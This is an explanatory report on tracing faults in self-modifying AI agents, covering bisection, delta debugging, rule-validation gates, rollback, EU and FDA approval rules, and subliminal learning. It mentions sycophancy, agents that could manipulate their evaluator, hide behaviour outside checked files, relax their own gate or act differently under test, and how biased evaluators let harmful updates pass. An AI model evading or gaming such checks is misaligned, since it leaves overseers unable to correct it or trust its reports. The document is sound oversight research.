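Bisection is the quickest way to find the first bad version. Suppose version 0 behaves well and version 64 does not. The team tests version 32. If it behaves well, the fault came later, and the team tests version 48 next. If it misbehaves, the team tests version 16. Each test halves the range, so six tests are enough (2⁶ = 64).

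Each test of an AI agent is a batch of tasks, and chance can produce the wrong result. If the fault raised the violation rate from 2% to 10%, 200 tasks per version will almost always be enough. If it raised the rate only to 4%, the shop needs about 1,500 tasks per version to keep the chance of a wrong result near 1%. Over six tests, that still leaves about a 6% chance of at least one error, which would send the rest of the search into the wrong half of the history. The shop should therefore retest the version the search identifies, and the one before it, with a larger batch.

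Bisection also assumes that the fault arrived in a single step. In the shop's slow drift, each update added 0.2 percentage points to the violation rate. If the shop treats 4% as the limit, the search will identify the tenth update, because that is when the rate reached the limit. Undoing that update would bring the rate back only to 3.8%.

### Removing one change at a time

An ablation removes one change from the present version and reruns the same tasks. It measures how much that change contributes to the agent's current behaviour with all the other changes in place.

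Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in spring 2026, the company traced weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse at coding to three changes. Staff made these changes rather than the model, but the search for a cause works the same way for self-modification. On 4 March they lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March they released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. On 16 April they added an instruction to keep answers short.

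Each change affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. The length instruction had passed several weeks of testing. The company found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Removing lines can only reveal effects that the tests measure, so an investigator may need new tests as well as old versions of the system.

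According to Anthropic, the length instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI's early assessment was similar: several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem together. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Two harmless changes that do harm together

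Suppose the shop's agent has updated itself eight times since the last good version. Update 3 changed its instructions, so it no longer asks for a photo when a customer reports damage. Update 6 changed its refund tool, so refunds under $40 no longer need an employee's approval. The shop tests four versions of the agent on 200 false damage claims for cheap items and counts how many each version pays.

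| | Employee approves every refund | No approval under $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks for a photo | 2 | 3 |
| Agent does not ask | 3 | 120 |

Without photos, the employee still catches nearly all the false claims. Without the employee, the photos do. The size of the interaction is the effect of both updates minus their separate effects:

I = f(both) − f(3 only) − f(6 only) + f(neither) = 120 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 116

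Of the 118 extra payments, 116 therefore come from the combination.

Bisection tests version 4, which includes update 3 but not update 6, and finds no fault. Version 5 also passes but version 6 fails, so the search identifies update 6 as the cause. If the agent had made the two updates in the opposite order, the search would have identified update 3, the photo rule, instead. Yet removing either update from version 8 fixes the fault.

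Computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed delta debugging for such cases after a new release of a program he relied on, with 178,000 changed lines, stopped working with his own software. The method, described in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999), tests each half of the changes separately. If one half fails by itself, the search continues there. If both halves pass, the fault needs changes from both, so the method searches each half while keeping the other half's changes applied. Zeller's worked example also has eight changes, with the fault in 3 and 6, so the same steps apply to the shop's case.

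| Test | Updates in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Good |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Good |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | Good |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5 to 8 | Bad |
| 5 | 3 and 5 to 8 | Bad, so update 3 is needed |
| 6 | 1 to 4 and 5, 6 | Bad |
| 7 | 1 to 4 and 5 | Good, so update 6 is needed |

Zeller calls the result a minimal failure-inducing set. No test passes when all the changes in the set are applied, whatever other changes are added, and no smaller part of the set produces the failure.

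The method is certain to find a minimal set of changes only if adding a change never cures a fault, only one set of changes causes the fault, and every combination of changes gives a testable program. A self-modifying agent can break all three conditions. For example, a later update may compensate for an earlier one, or it may edit a note that the earlier one created and so can't be applied without it. Zeller's extended version treats combinations that can't be tested as unresolved and tries smaller groups of changes. Keeping related changes together, such as those from the same date or in the same file, also helps.

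Redundant changes are harder to find. Suppose the agent wrote "do not ask for a photo" in its instructions and later in its memory, and either copy alone causes the fault. Removing one copy has no effect, so ablating changes one at a time would miss both. Bisection would find the earlier copy, but the fault would remain after the shop deleted it. Testing every pair would reveal both copies, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Eight updates form 28 pairs and 64 form 2,016, which would require more than 400,000 tasks at 200 tasks per pair. It usually takes fewer tasks to remove the first cause, test again and repeat the search if the fault persists.

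### What "the cause" means

In the refund example, the fault required both updates, so the investigator should report both as the cause, even though the fault first appeared with update 6. Undoing either one would fix it, so the choice between them is practical. Restoring approval takes up employees' time, while restoring photo requests annoys honest customers.

The cause also depends on the baseline and the tasks. If the probe set contained only honest claims, neither update would appear harmful. If employees had never approved refunds, the photo rule alone would be the cause.

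The shop can test a self-modifying system "without update 3" in two ways. It can remove the update from the present version and leave everything else alone. This measures what update 3 contributes now. It can also return to version 2, block the update and let the agent continue from there, perhaps writing quite different updates later. This measures everything that followed from update 3. If the missing photos led the agent to write forty notes about generous refunds, the first test leaves those notes in place and may make update 3 look unimportant.

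Nakajima's forks suit the second test, but each side of a fork needs many runs. All these tests should use a dummy payment system so that they don't issue real refunds.

### The Self-Healing Harness

Some harmful combinations can be caught before the change persists. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, the agent proposes rules for its own behaviour and a gate outside the agent decides which to keep. The agent can read and write rules, but it can't edit the gate, the stored test cases, the evaluator that scores its work or the record of why the gate accepted each rule. The model's weights stay fixed.

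The process has four stages:

1. **Detect.** After each turn, the evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It looks for a stall, meaning ten turns without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score is still below 0.5, or for a fall of more than 0.15 below the best score. A low score alone does not count, because the agent may simply be at the start of a long task.
2. **Notice.** If a closer check of the agent's tool use confirms a failure, the harness stores the session as a test case. The agent receives a notice either way.
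3. **Heal.** The agent reads the notice, inspects what went wrong and writes a rule, such as "check the path before deleting a file". The rule takes effect provisionally.
4. **Validate.** The gate tests the rule and keeps or retires it.

The gate normally replays at most three failure cases, which resemble the problem that prompted the rule, and at most two protected cases. A protected case is a stored session together with the measures on which it scored well. Let Δⱼ(sᵢ) be the new score minus the old score on measure j in session i. To pass, a rule has to meet two conditions:

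- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the measure that the rule should improve, in at least one failure case
- Δⱼ(sᵢ) > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed case

The second condition takes precedence, so even a large improvement can't make up for damage elsewhere.

When replay is impossible or inconclusive, the gate uses a forward trial, which keeps the rule if, over the next three sessions, the original failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. This test is much weaker, because it has no protected cases and the new sessions may be easier. If there is no earlier history, the gate sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so the rule passes unless the failure occurs in all three sessions. A useless rule against a failure that affects half of all sessions would then pass seven times out of eight. Terminal-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, did not allow replay, and the gate kept all 70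 rules proposed there.

A final check, the corpus guard, replays the stored cases with all accepted rules in force. It fails the whole set if any case has dropped by 0.05 or more on any measure.

### What the gate rejected

The researchers ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with and without the harness on four sets of tasks, for 16 paired comparisons. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Of the rejected rules, 383 failed replay. Of these, 172 had not improved the case that prompted them. The other 211, or 55%, had fixed that case but damaged something that previously worked, so a gate that tested only the prompting case would have accepted all of them.

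This is good evidence that an agent's repairs often have side effects, but the number is rough. Five sessions with four measures each give 20 comparisons. If each comparison had a 2% chance of showing a drop of 0.05 through luck, the gate would reject a harmless rule about a third of the time. The researchers did not repeat replays to see whether the verdicts agreed. On the other hand, two protected cases can't reveal much of the damage a rule might do. The harness also stores only sessions in which something failed, so the gate never checks a rule against a fully successful session.

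The paired results favour the harness, but the gains are small. The average task-completion score was higher in all 16 pairs, and the share of tasks completed in all four attempts was higher in 12 and equal in 4. Only two of the 16 confidence intervals for the difference in completion score excluded zero. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. On simulated retail customer service, Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701. With 16 intervals at the 95% level, about one would exclude zero by chance. The consistent direction is more convincing, although the pairs are not independent because all four models worked on the same tasks.

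The experiment can't show that the gate produced these gains, because the researchers did not run a version in which every proposed rule persisted immediately. Adding the 211 rejected rules back in would not be a valid way to predict that version's results. Once an agent keeps one bad rule, it meets different failures and writes different rules afterwards.

Running the tasks cost $177 without the harness and $211 with it. Repairs added another $93, bringing the total to $304, or 1.72 times the original cost. Tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long with the harness, mainly because the agent waited for the evaluator after each turn.

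Rules that were acceptable individually could also do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness's advantage of 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks became a disadvantage of 0.016 in the last quarter, while the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the extra text may have distracted the model. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and this was one of only five runs that the researchers examined in this way.

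The corpus guard was unlikely to catch this decline because it replays only stored failures, while the decline was spread over all tasks. The average loss was also smaller than the guard's margin of 0.05 per case, and a replay may not reproduce how the agent searches through 70 rules during live work. Bisection would do little better if each rule contributed only slightly to the decline. Limiting the number of rules, or periodically testing the agent with half of them removed, would address the problem more directly.

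### Errors and evasion

During development, the evaluator wrongly penalised agents for reading their notices and rules, which it treated as irrelevant activity. This error appeared in 14% of the sampled explanations, and 31 sessions wrongly received a score of zero. After the researchers changed the evaluator's instructions, the rate fell to 0.17%, and only one session wrongly received a zero. Both sides of the paired comparisons used the corrected instructions.

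An evaluator that consistently scores changes too high is more dangerous, because it can let harmful ones through. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed updates. A gate that took the evaluator's scores at face value accepted a harmful update in none of the series when the evaluator's bias was 0.10, but in 2,997 when it was 0.25. The paper's own, stricter gate accepted none in either case, though with small samples it recognised fewer of the good updates. Since such a failure can begin abruptly, a gate's clean record is little indication of how close its evaluator's bias is to the level at which the gate fails.

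The Self-Healing Harness assumes that the agent is not adversarial. It offers no defence against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, stores behaviour outside the rule files or writes a rule whose harm the measures can't detect. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can evade the checks in these ways without hostile intent. The measures also cover only task performance, so a rule that made the agent faster but less careful with private data could pass every test.

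### Rollback and residual drift

Rollback restores one or more components to an earlier version, and its difficulty depends on the component. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) notes that an agent's operator can delete a stored memory or keep versions of a workflow, but undoing a harmful weight update may require an old checkpoint or a new training run. The checkpoint is the safer choice, because Shao and colleagues tried a short round of safety training and it did not return their evolved model to its starting level.

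*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance. An old prompt may refer to a tool that no longer exists, or depend on a memory format the agent has since changed. A recovery package therefore has to include the matching tool versions and settings, and either a snapshot of the memory or a way to reverse the changes to it.

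Residual drift is the part of a behavioural shift that remains after rollback. With d as the distance between two versions' behaviour on the same tasks, its share of the original shift is

H = d(baseline, restored version) / d(baseline, drifted version)

A value of 0 means the rollback restored the baseline behaviour, and 1 means the restored version is as far from the baseline as the drifted one was. Suppose the shop's agent immediately refunded 10% of damaged items at baseline and 25% after drifting. If rollback brings this down to 16%, then H = (16 − 10)/(25 − 10) = 6/15 = 0.4.

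If the shop restores every component, and neither the provider's model nor the environment has changed, H is zero apart from random variation, because the agent is the same system as before. Residual drift therefore comes mainly from partial rollback. People are most likely to restore the component that is easiest to read, but that component may already have caused changes in others.

### Tallam's five layers

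Tallam divides an agent into five layers and compares how well people can observe changes in each.

| Layer | Observability | Means of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | Indirect, through behaviour | Outside evaluation |
| 2. Post-training alignment | Indirect, through behaviour | Safety tests of the model |
| 3. Self-description | High | Compare, approve, revert |
| 4. Memory | Medium | Read the contents, review what the agent tends to store |
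| 5. Changes to the weights | Very low | Checkpoints, behavioural tests, outside gates |

The first two layers are normally fixed by the time an agent starts work. The other three, going from the self-description to the weights, are progressively harder to observe and have more influence on behaviour.

Tallam combines these properties into a "governance load", which is high for layers that change often, strongly affect behaviour, and are hard to reverse and observe. The example values are 0.02 for the self-description, 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weights. Tallam chose the inputs for illustration, so the values reflect opinion rather than measurement. The scheme also has no separate layer for tools or the harness's code, which can matter as much as memory. In the refund example, one of the two harmful changes was to a tool.

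The longer an edit to the self-description stays in force, the more memories the agent forms under it, and the less reversing the edit will achieve. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem. Reviews should therefore keep pace with the deepest layer that can change. For example, an agent that writes memories every hour needs its self-description reviewed more than once a month.

### Two experiments on restoring the self-description

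In the first experiment, Tallam restored the original self-description, left the memory in place, and measured a residual share of 0.68. The experiment used five tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The figure is hard to interpret because of the small number of tasks, the missing control for extra text, and three other details of the design.

The memories came from conversations in which users explicitly asked for fast, confident answers with few caveats. One asked the agent to "please remember" that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that still gives short, decisive answers after the rollback may be doing what these users asked. If so, the experiment shows that stored preferences can override a general self-description, a useful but unsurprising result.

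The scale also ended at 7, and the agent with the edited text scored 7 both with and without memories, so any further strengthening of the effect by memory could not have appeared in the scores. If the scale had been longer and the agent had scored 9, the residual share would have been (5.4 − 2.0) / (9.0 − 2.0), or 0.49. The judge could see the active self-description for each answer, and this may have influenced its scores.

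The second experiment, a pilot for a larger study, used neither the judge nor the suggestive memories. It tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks with three random seeds. The memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam compared each answer with the untouched agent's answer to the same task by measuring their embedding distance (one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors).

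| Average embedding distance from the untouched agent | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited self-description, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited self-description with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

Tallam's residual shares for each task averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini (95% interval 0.72 to 0.85) and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.74 to 0.85). A second measure, the number of character edits needed to turn one answer into the other, gave 0.92 and 0.95. It is less informative because it depends heavily on length, and GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the untouched agent but 575 after the restoration.

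Tallam concedes that these distances may have little to do with memories carrying the edit forward. Any change to a model's context can change the wording of its answers, and adding 50 questions and answers is a large change. In this pilot, Tallam had written the memories in advance, so the restored agent would have received the same text even if nobody had edited its self-description.

The untouched agent's distance is zero only because Tallam compared each of its answers with itself. Suppose irrelevant text of the same length would change the wording of GPT-4o mini's answers enough to put them 0.10 away from the originals. Subtracting 0.10 from both average distances gives a rough residual share of (0.149 − 0.10) / (0.196 − 0.10), or 0.51. If irrelevant text accounted for 0.14, the share would be only 0.16.

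The planned larger study, with 2,700 responses, adds a condition that restores the self-description and clears the memory. By itself this will prove little, because an agent with its original text and an empty memory sends the same request as the untouched agent, and the provider's model keeps nothing between calls. The more informative addition is a condition with neutral filler of the same length as the memories.

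Dabas and colleagues used neutral memories as a similar control, though they did not test a rollback. They also found that even a small proportion of biased memories could cause nearly the full effect. If this holds for other kinds of drift, deleting most of the notes from a bad period may achieve little.

Together, these studies suggest that restoring an agent's instructions while keeping its memory does not reliably restore its behaviour, so checking the restored file is not enough to confirm that a rollback is complete. The experiments do not establish how much of the remaining difference comes from what the agent learned under the bad instructions. They also do not show that such drift is permanent, because both used agents with fixed weights, whose memories an operator could delete.

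### Cleaning the memory

For the shop, the simplest complete rollback restores the instructions, tools and memory from the same date. If the fault is six weeks old, though, this also deletes six weeks of useful notes about products and customers. The audit trail allows a narrower repair. The shop can find every note the agent wrote while the bad rule was in force and set those notes aside, along with later summaries that drew on them. It can then run the original probe set on the restored agent and return the useful notes in groups, testing the agent after each group.

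Some residue is intentional. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that can ask to return to an earlier state when its current approach isn't working, and that keeps a lesson about what went wrong so it doesn't repeat the mistake. But a lesson can also bring the drift back. If the shop's agent returns to an earlier version with the note "photo requests make customers angry", it may soon drop the photo rule again. The log should therefore record each lesson as a new change, and the gate should test it.

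### Effects that rollback leaves in place

Restoring the agent does not recover the money it has paid out. If it paid 400 false claims averaging $30, the shop has still lost $12,000. As Nakajima notes, a tool that changes the outside world does so when it first runs, and a replay reproduces only the record. The shop can sometimes correct the effects with another action, such as sending a corrected invoice or requesting repayment, using the log to find the customers affected. But it cannot recall an email that disclosed someone's card details. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore advises identifying irreversible actions before a change takes effect and applying stricter controls to them.

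These outside effects can also bring the drift back. Customers who received easy refunds have left good ratings and may expect the same treatment next time. If the restored agent learns from those ratings, it may again propose the rule the shop has just removed. The shop should exclude the affected ratings from the agent's feedback. The gate's protected cases should also include the false claims that exposed the fault.

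## When a changed system needs new approval

Rollback returns an agent to a version that someone has already approved. An agent that keeps learning moves away from that version, so whoever approved it needs to know whether the approval still applies.

A change is authorised if an existing approval covers it. The approval may come from a regulator, a customer or a company's own safety team, and it can cover one version, a range of versions or a procedure for making changes. Let θ₀ be the version the approver examined and θ the version now in use.

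| What the approval covers | θ is authorised if | What the record has to show | What the monitor has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | θ = θ₀ | Matching hashes for every component | Nothing more |
| A range of versions | The measurements m(θ) lie within permitted limits R | Which version produced each measurement | Each quantity in m, precisely enough to compare it with R |
| A procedure | Every step from θ₀ to θ followed the procedure | An unbroken chain of changes, with the test evidence for each | That the procedure still gives acceptable results |

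The first kind is the easiest to check, but the approval ends as soon as the agent saves a new note to its memory. The owner can prevent this only by switching off the memory, which also stops the agent from learning.

When approval covers a range of behaviour, the approver relies mostly on monitoring to check that the system stays within it. Suppose the online shop may use any version of its agent that breaks a rule in less than 4% of tasks. A drift alarm goes off only when there is strong evidence that the agent has left this range, but a strict approver would want strong evidence that it is still inside. Four violations in 200 tasks, a typical result for the original version, would not raise an alarm. But they are weak evidence of compliance, because an agent with a 4% rate would have four or fewer violations about one time in ten. Twenty violations in 1,000 tasks would be much stronger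 evidence, because an agent with a 4% rate would have that few less than one time in a thousand.

Approval of a procedure for making changes depends more on the audit record, because two identical agents can differ in status. If one acquired its instructions through the gate and the other through an unlogged edit, only the first is authorised. The approval also has to specify the gate's version, since an agent that relaxes its own gate has changed the procedure. If the procedure compares each version only with the one before, small changes can add up to almost any behaviour, so the approval also has to set a permitted range.

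### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on changed systems mainly concern high-risk systems. Some of these have uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need third-party assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. The shop's refund agent is probably in neither group. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer service agents under the Act's transparency rules and treats them as high-risk only if they feed into decisions on credit or insurance.

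The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026, the date that many sources, including Nannini and colleagues, still give. The new dates will not move automatically if technical standards are late.

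Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems for public authorities. An agent's notes may not count as part of its design, particularly as the assessment concerns a type or model rather than a single installation. If they don't, a recruitment agent released in November 2027 could rewrite its notes for years without coming under the high-risk rules.

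Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring after release. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, and it does not mention diffs or parent versions. Still, a self-modifying agent's log could hardly serve its purpose without recording the agent's own edits, since any of them might contribute to a substantial modification.

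Article 3(23) defines that term. The current wording, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets three conditions:

1. The change takes place after release.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements.
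3. The change affects compliance with those requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A large change can therefore be authorised because the provider planned it, even though a smaller, unplanned one might not be. As worded, the third condition is not limited to harmful effects, so an unplanned improvement in accuracy might also count.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if it stays with its current user. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Omnibus amended Article 43, but the Commission's page doesn't yet show the amendments,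 so a provider should check the current wording before relying on this exception.

*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is stricter than the definition in one respect. It calls for a new assessment when a change *may* affect compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example.

The exception for learning systems seems to require more than a general expectation that the system will learn. A provider that writes "The agent will write notes about its work" has predicted that the memory will change, but has not determined what the notes will contain or how they will affect performance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a regulation think tank, adds that performance has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a broader first assessment can reduce the need for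 later ones.

A new assessment does not always involve an outside reviewer. For every Annex III category except biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

After release, the provider also has to collect and review experience from the system's use, to find out whether the system needs immediate corrective or preventive action. This applies even if the system hasn't been substantially modified. For example, if an unchanged agent becomes less accurate because it is serving a new kind of customer, the provider still has to find and correct the problem.

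An agent can also move into a high-risk use on its own. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Suppose a general office assistant stores a note about how a manager likes to compare job applicants, then starts ranking applicants without being asked. Its actual use has changed, but arguably not its intended purpose. CERRE considers the present rules poorly suited to such cases. General-purpose systems also usually lack an initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline.

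### Whether drift counts as a substantial modification

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change while an agent is in use. Choosing tools from a documented list is not a substantial modification if the provider tested this behaviour in the first assessment. A change in the agent's weights through live use may be a substantial modification, unless the provider foresaw and tested the learning. The hardest case is emergent drift, for instance when memories from many sessions gradually change what an agent does, or when it combines permitted tools to do work that nobody documented.

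A provider that can't detect such drift can't tell whether the agent is still within the limits of its assessment. Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider therefore can't show compliance with the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't lawfully go on the EU market. At a minimum, they want providers to save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess the agent when drift passes a threshold.

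Nannini and colleagues' argument is strongest where it relies on the provider's duty to be able to show compliance, which applies whatever caused the drift. It is weaker where it relies on the definition of substantial modification, because Article 3(23) concerns a change that affects compliance, and drift is usually the effect of a change, such as a new note or a replaced model. They also overstate the evidence that providers can measure drift, because they treat Rath's simulation as an empirical study. They present their conclusion as the current legal position, but after the Omnibus it concerns duties that begin in 2027 and 2028.

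CERRE's paper argues against a broad reading of "substantial modification". Developers update AI systems constantly, and providers might stop improving them if every update risked a new round of compliance work. The paper therefore wants routine changes to stay outside the rules, and notes that monitoring after release applies anyway. This seems right for changes like the shop agent's repair of its date calculation, where delay would only prolong the fault. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, and they have an interest in a narrow reading, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.

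Older product law also supports a narrow reading. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, treats updated software as a new product only if the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the update alters the hazard or raises the risk, and somebody supplies the modified product or puts it into service. An agent that edits itself at a customer's site might never meet the last condition, because nobody supplies it again. Article 43(4) closes this gap for high-risk AI by requiring a new assessment even when the system stays where it is.

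Neither reading deals well with connected systems. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to set alarm thresholds from that estimate. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may give worse warnings even though nobody has modified it.

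### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way to approve changes in advance. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without the new submissions they would otherwise need. The agency's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

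1. The description of modifications lists specific planned changes, such as retraining a model to improve its sensitivity or adding support for another scanner. It states whether the software will make each change automatically, and whether all devices will receive the same change.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result against acceptance criteria and release the update.
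3. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, and weighs the benefits and risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The third part would address the problem with the shop's photo and refund updates, which were harmful only in combination. It works only for changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, and these are difficult to describe if the agent decides for itself what to change.

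The manufacturer runs the tests and documents the results in its quality system. The FDA reviews the method in advance instead of approving each new version, and the manufacturer can't release a version under the plan if it fails the acceptance criteria.

The plan must keep the device within its intended use. It covers only listed changes that the manufacturer makes according to the protocol. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. Other changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules. For devices cleared through the common 510(k) route, those rules require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In guidance from 2017, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare the device with the version it last cleared and to consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then.

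Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, section 515C says the manufacturer may only compare the new device with the version from before those changes. Without this rule, small differences could accumulate from one product to the next.

### Five hundred small edits

Suppose a hospital's agent examines chest X-rays and moves patients with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue. It would probably be a medical device in both jurisdictions, and high-risk in the EU. The approved version detects 95% of cases, and the hospital needs at least 90%. Over a year, the agent writes 500 notes about scanners and local practice to its memory. Each note lowers the detection rate by 0.02 percentage points, so it ends the year at 85%.

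| Condition of approval | First edit that breaks it |
|---|---|
| No change to the approved version | Edit 1 |
| Detection rate no more than 2 points below the approved version | Edit 101 |
| Detection rate of at least 90% | Edit 251 |
| No edit lowers the rate by more than 0.1 points | None |

It is not clear which row applies under EU law, because Article 3(23) refers to "a change" without saying whether a series of edits can count as one. If each edit counts separately, none may ever be a substantial modification, even though the agent falls below the hospital's minimum after edit 250. If the whole series counts as one change from the assessed version, it becomes substantial once the combined effect affects compliance, which could happen before the rate reaches 90%. If the provider planned for this kind of learning in advance and set a floor of 93%, the exception could cover the first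 100 edits but not the next.

CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether small updates have together become a substantial modification, but warns that this would add compliance work. Such a check is not currently required. The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described them as forthcoming.

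Under the FDA's approach, a change control plan that let the agent write any useful note would be too vague. Without a narrower plan, the manufacturer would have to compare the agent with the last cleared version, so the total loss since then would count. Which edit required a new submission would still be a matter of judgement.

A narrower plan might allow notes about scanner settings, in batches of 50, if each new version stays within two points of the approved one. If the tests were perfectly accurate, the first two batches would pass and bring the rate down to 93%. The third would fail, and the agent would continue without it, so the approval would remain valid. However, the notes would have to wait for testing, so the agent would learn in steps instead of continuously.

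A limit on cumulative deviation from the frozen baseline treats one large change and 500 small ones alike if they have the same total effect, so splitting a change into small pieces doesn't avoid review. As with bisection, though, identifying the edit that crosses the limit doesn't show what caused the decline.

In practice, testers also cannot observe the crossing exactly. A rate near 93% measured on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, equal to the effect of 40 edits. Reducing the error to the effect of one edit would take about 1.6 million X-rays.

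A better rule would authorise a version only if the agent had passed a test within the last 50 edits, with enough margin to allow for measurement error. If the last successful test followed edit 100 and nobody tested the agent again, the approval would lapse at edit 151. Auditors can identify that edit exactly from the log, even though no test can show when the detection rate crossed the limit.

A limit on the overall detection rate can miss a harmful edit, even when the rate is measured accurately. Suppose 499 of the agent's 500 edits have no effect, but edit 317 adds a note that images from one ward's portable scanner are usually poor and can wait. If this scanner produces 1% of the cases and their detection rate falls from 95% to 45%, the overall rate falls by half a percentage point. The agent remains within its two-point limit, but a reviewer who read the note would probably reject it.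 The approval should therefore set separate limits for important groups of patients and require a person to review any note that lowers a patient's priority.

Renewing the approval carries the same risk as replacing a baseline. If the two-point allowance restarts at each renewal, two renewals can let the rate fall to 89%, so each renewal should also include a test of the agent against the hospital's 90% minimum.

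## Whether records and monitoring can show that a system is still safe

The hospital's agent could stay within its approved limits while telling radiologists that one ward's X-rays could wait, so a system can meet the conditions of its approval and still be unsafe. Suppose a company does more than its approval requires by recording every change to its agent and running a probe set on each version, and it has had no alarm for a year. The company wants to conclude that the agent is still safe, meaning that serious harm is no more likely than the company judged acceptable at release.

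That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The audit trail records every change.
2. The record lets a reader foresee each change's effect.
3. The probes represent real use.
4. The agent acts under test as it acts in use.
5. The baseline was acceptable.
6. Alarms come before serious harm.

If the agent was acceptably safe at baseline, any serious fault must have arisen later, and the record or the probes should reveal it early enough for somebody to act. The better a reader can foresee the effects of recorded changes, the less the company needs probes, and vice versa, so the argument can survive some weakness in one or the other. If the argument fails, the agent may still be safe, but the company has lost its reason for thinking so.

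The premise that the record is complete is the easiest of these to defend, at least for the agent's own files, because the harness can compare their hashes with the log at the start of every session.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the record is least informative when a change affects the model's weights. One reason is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

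1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls.

The student often comes to prefer owls too. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, with a cat-loving teacher and 25,800 lists, a student that could adjust only a very small set of added weights named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could adjust all its weights.

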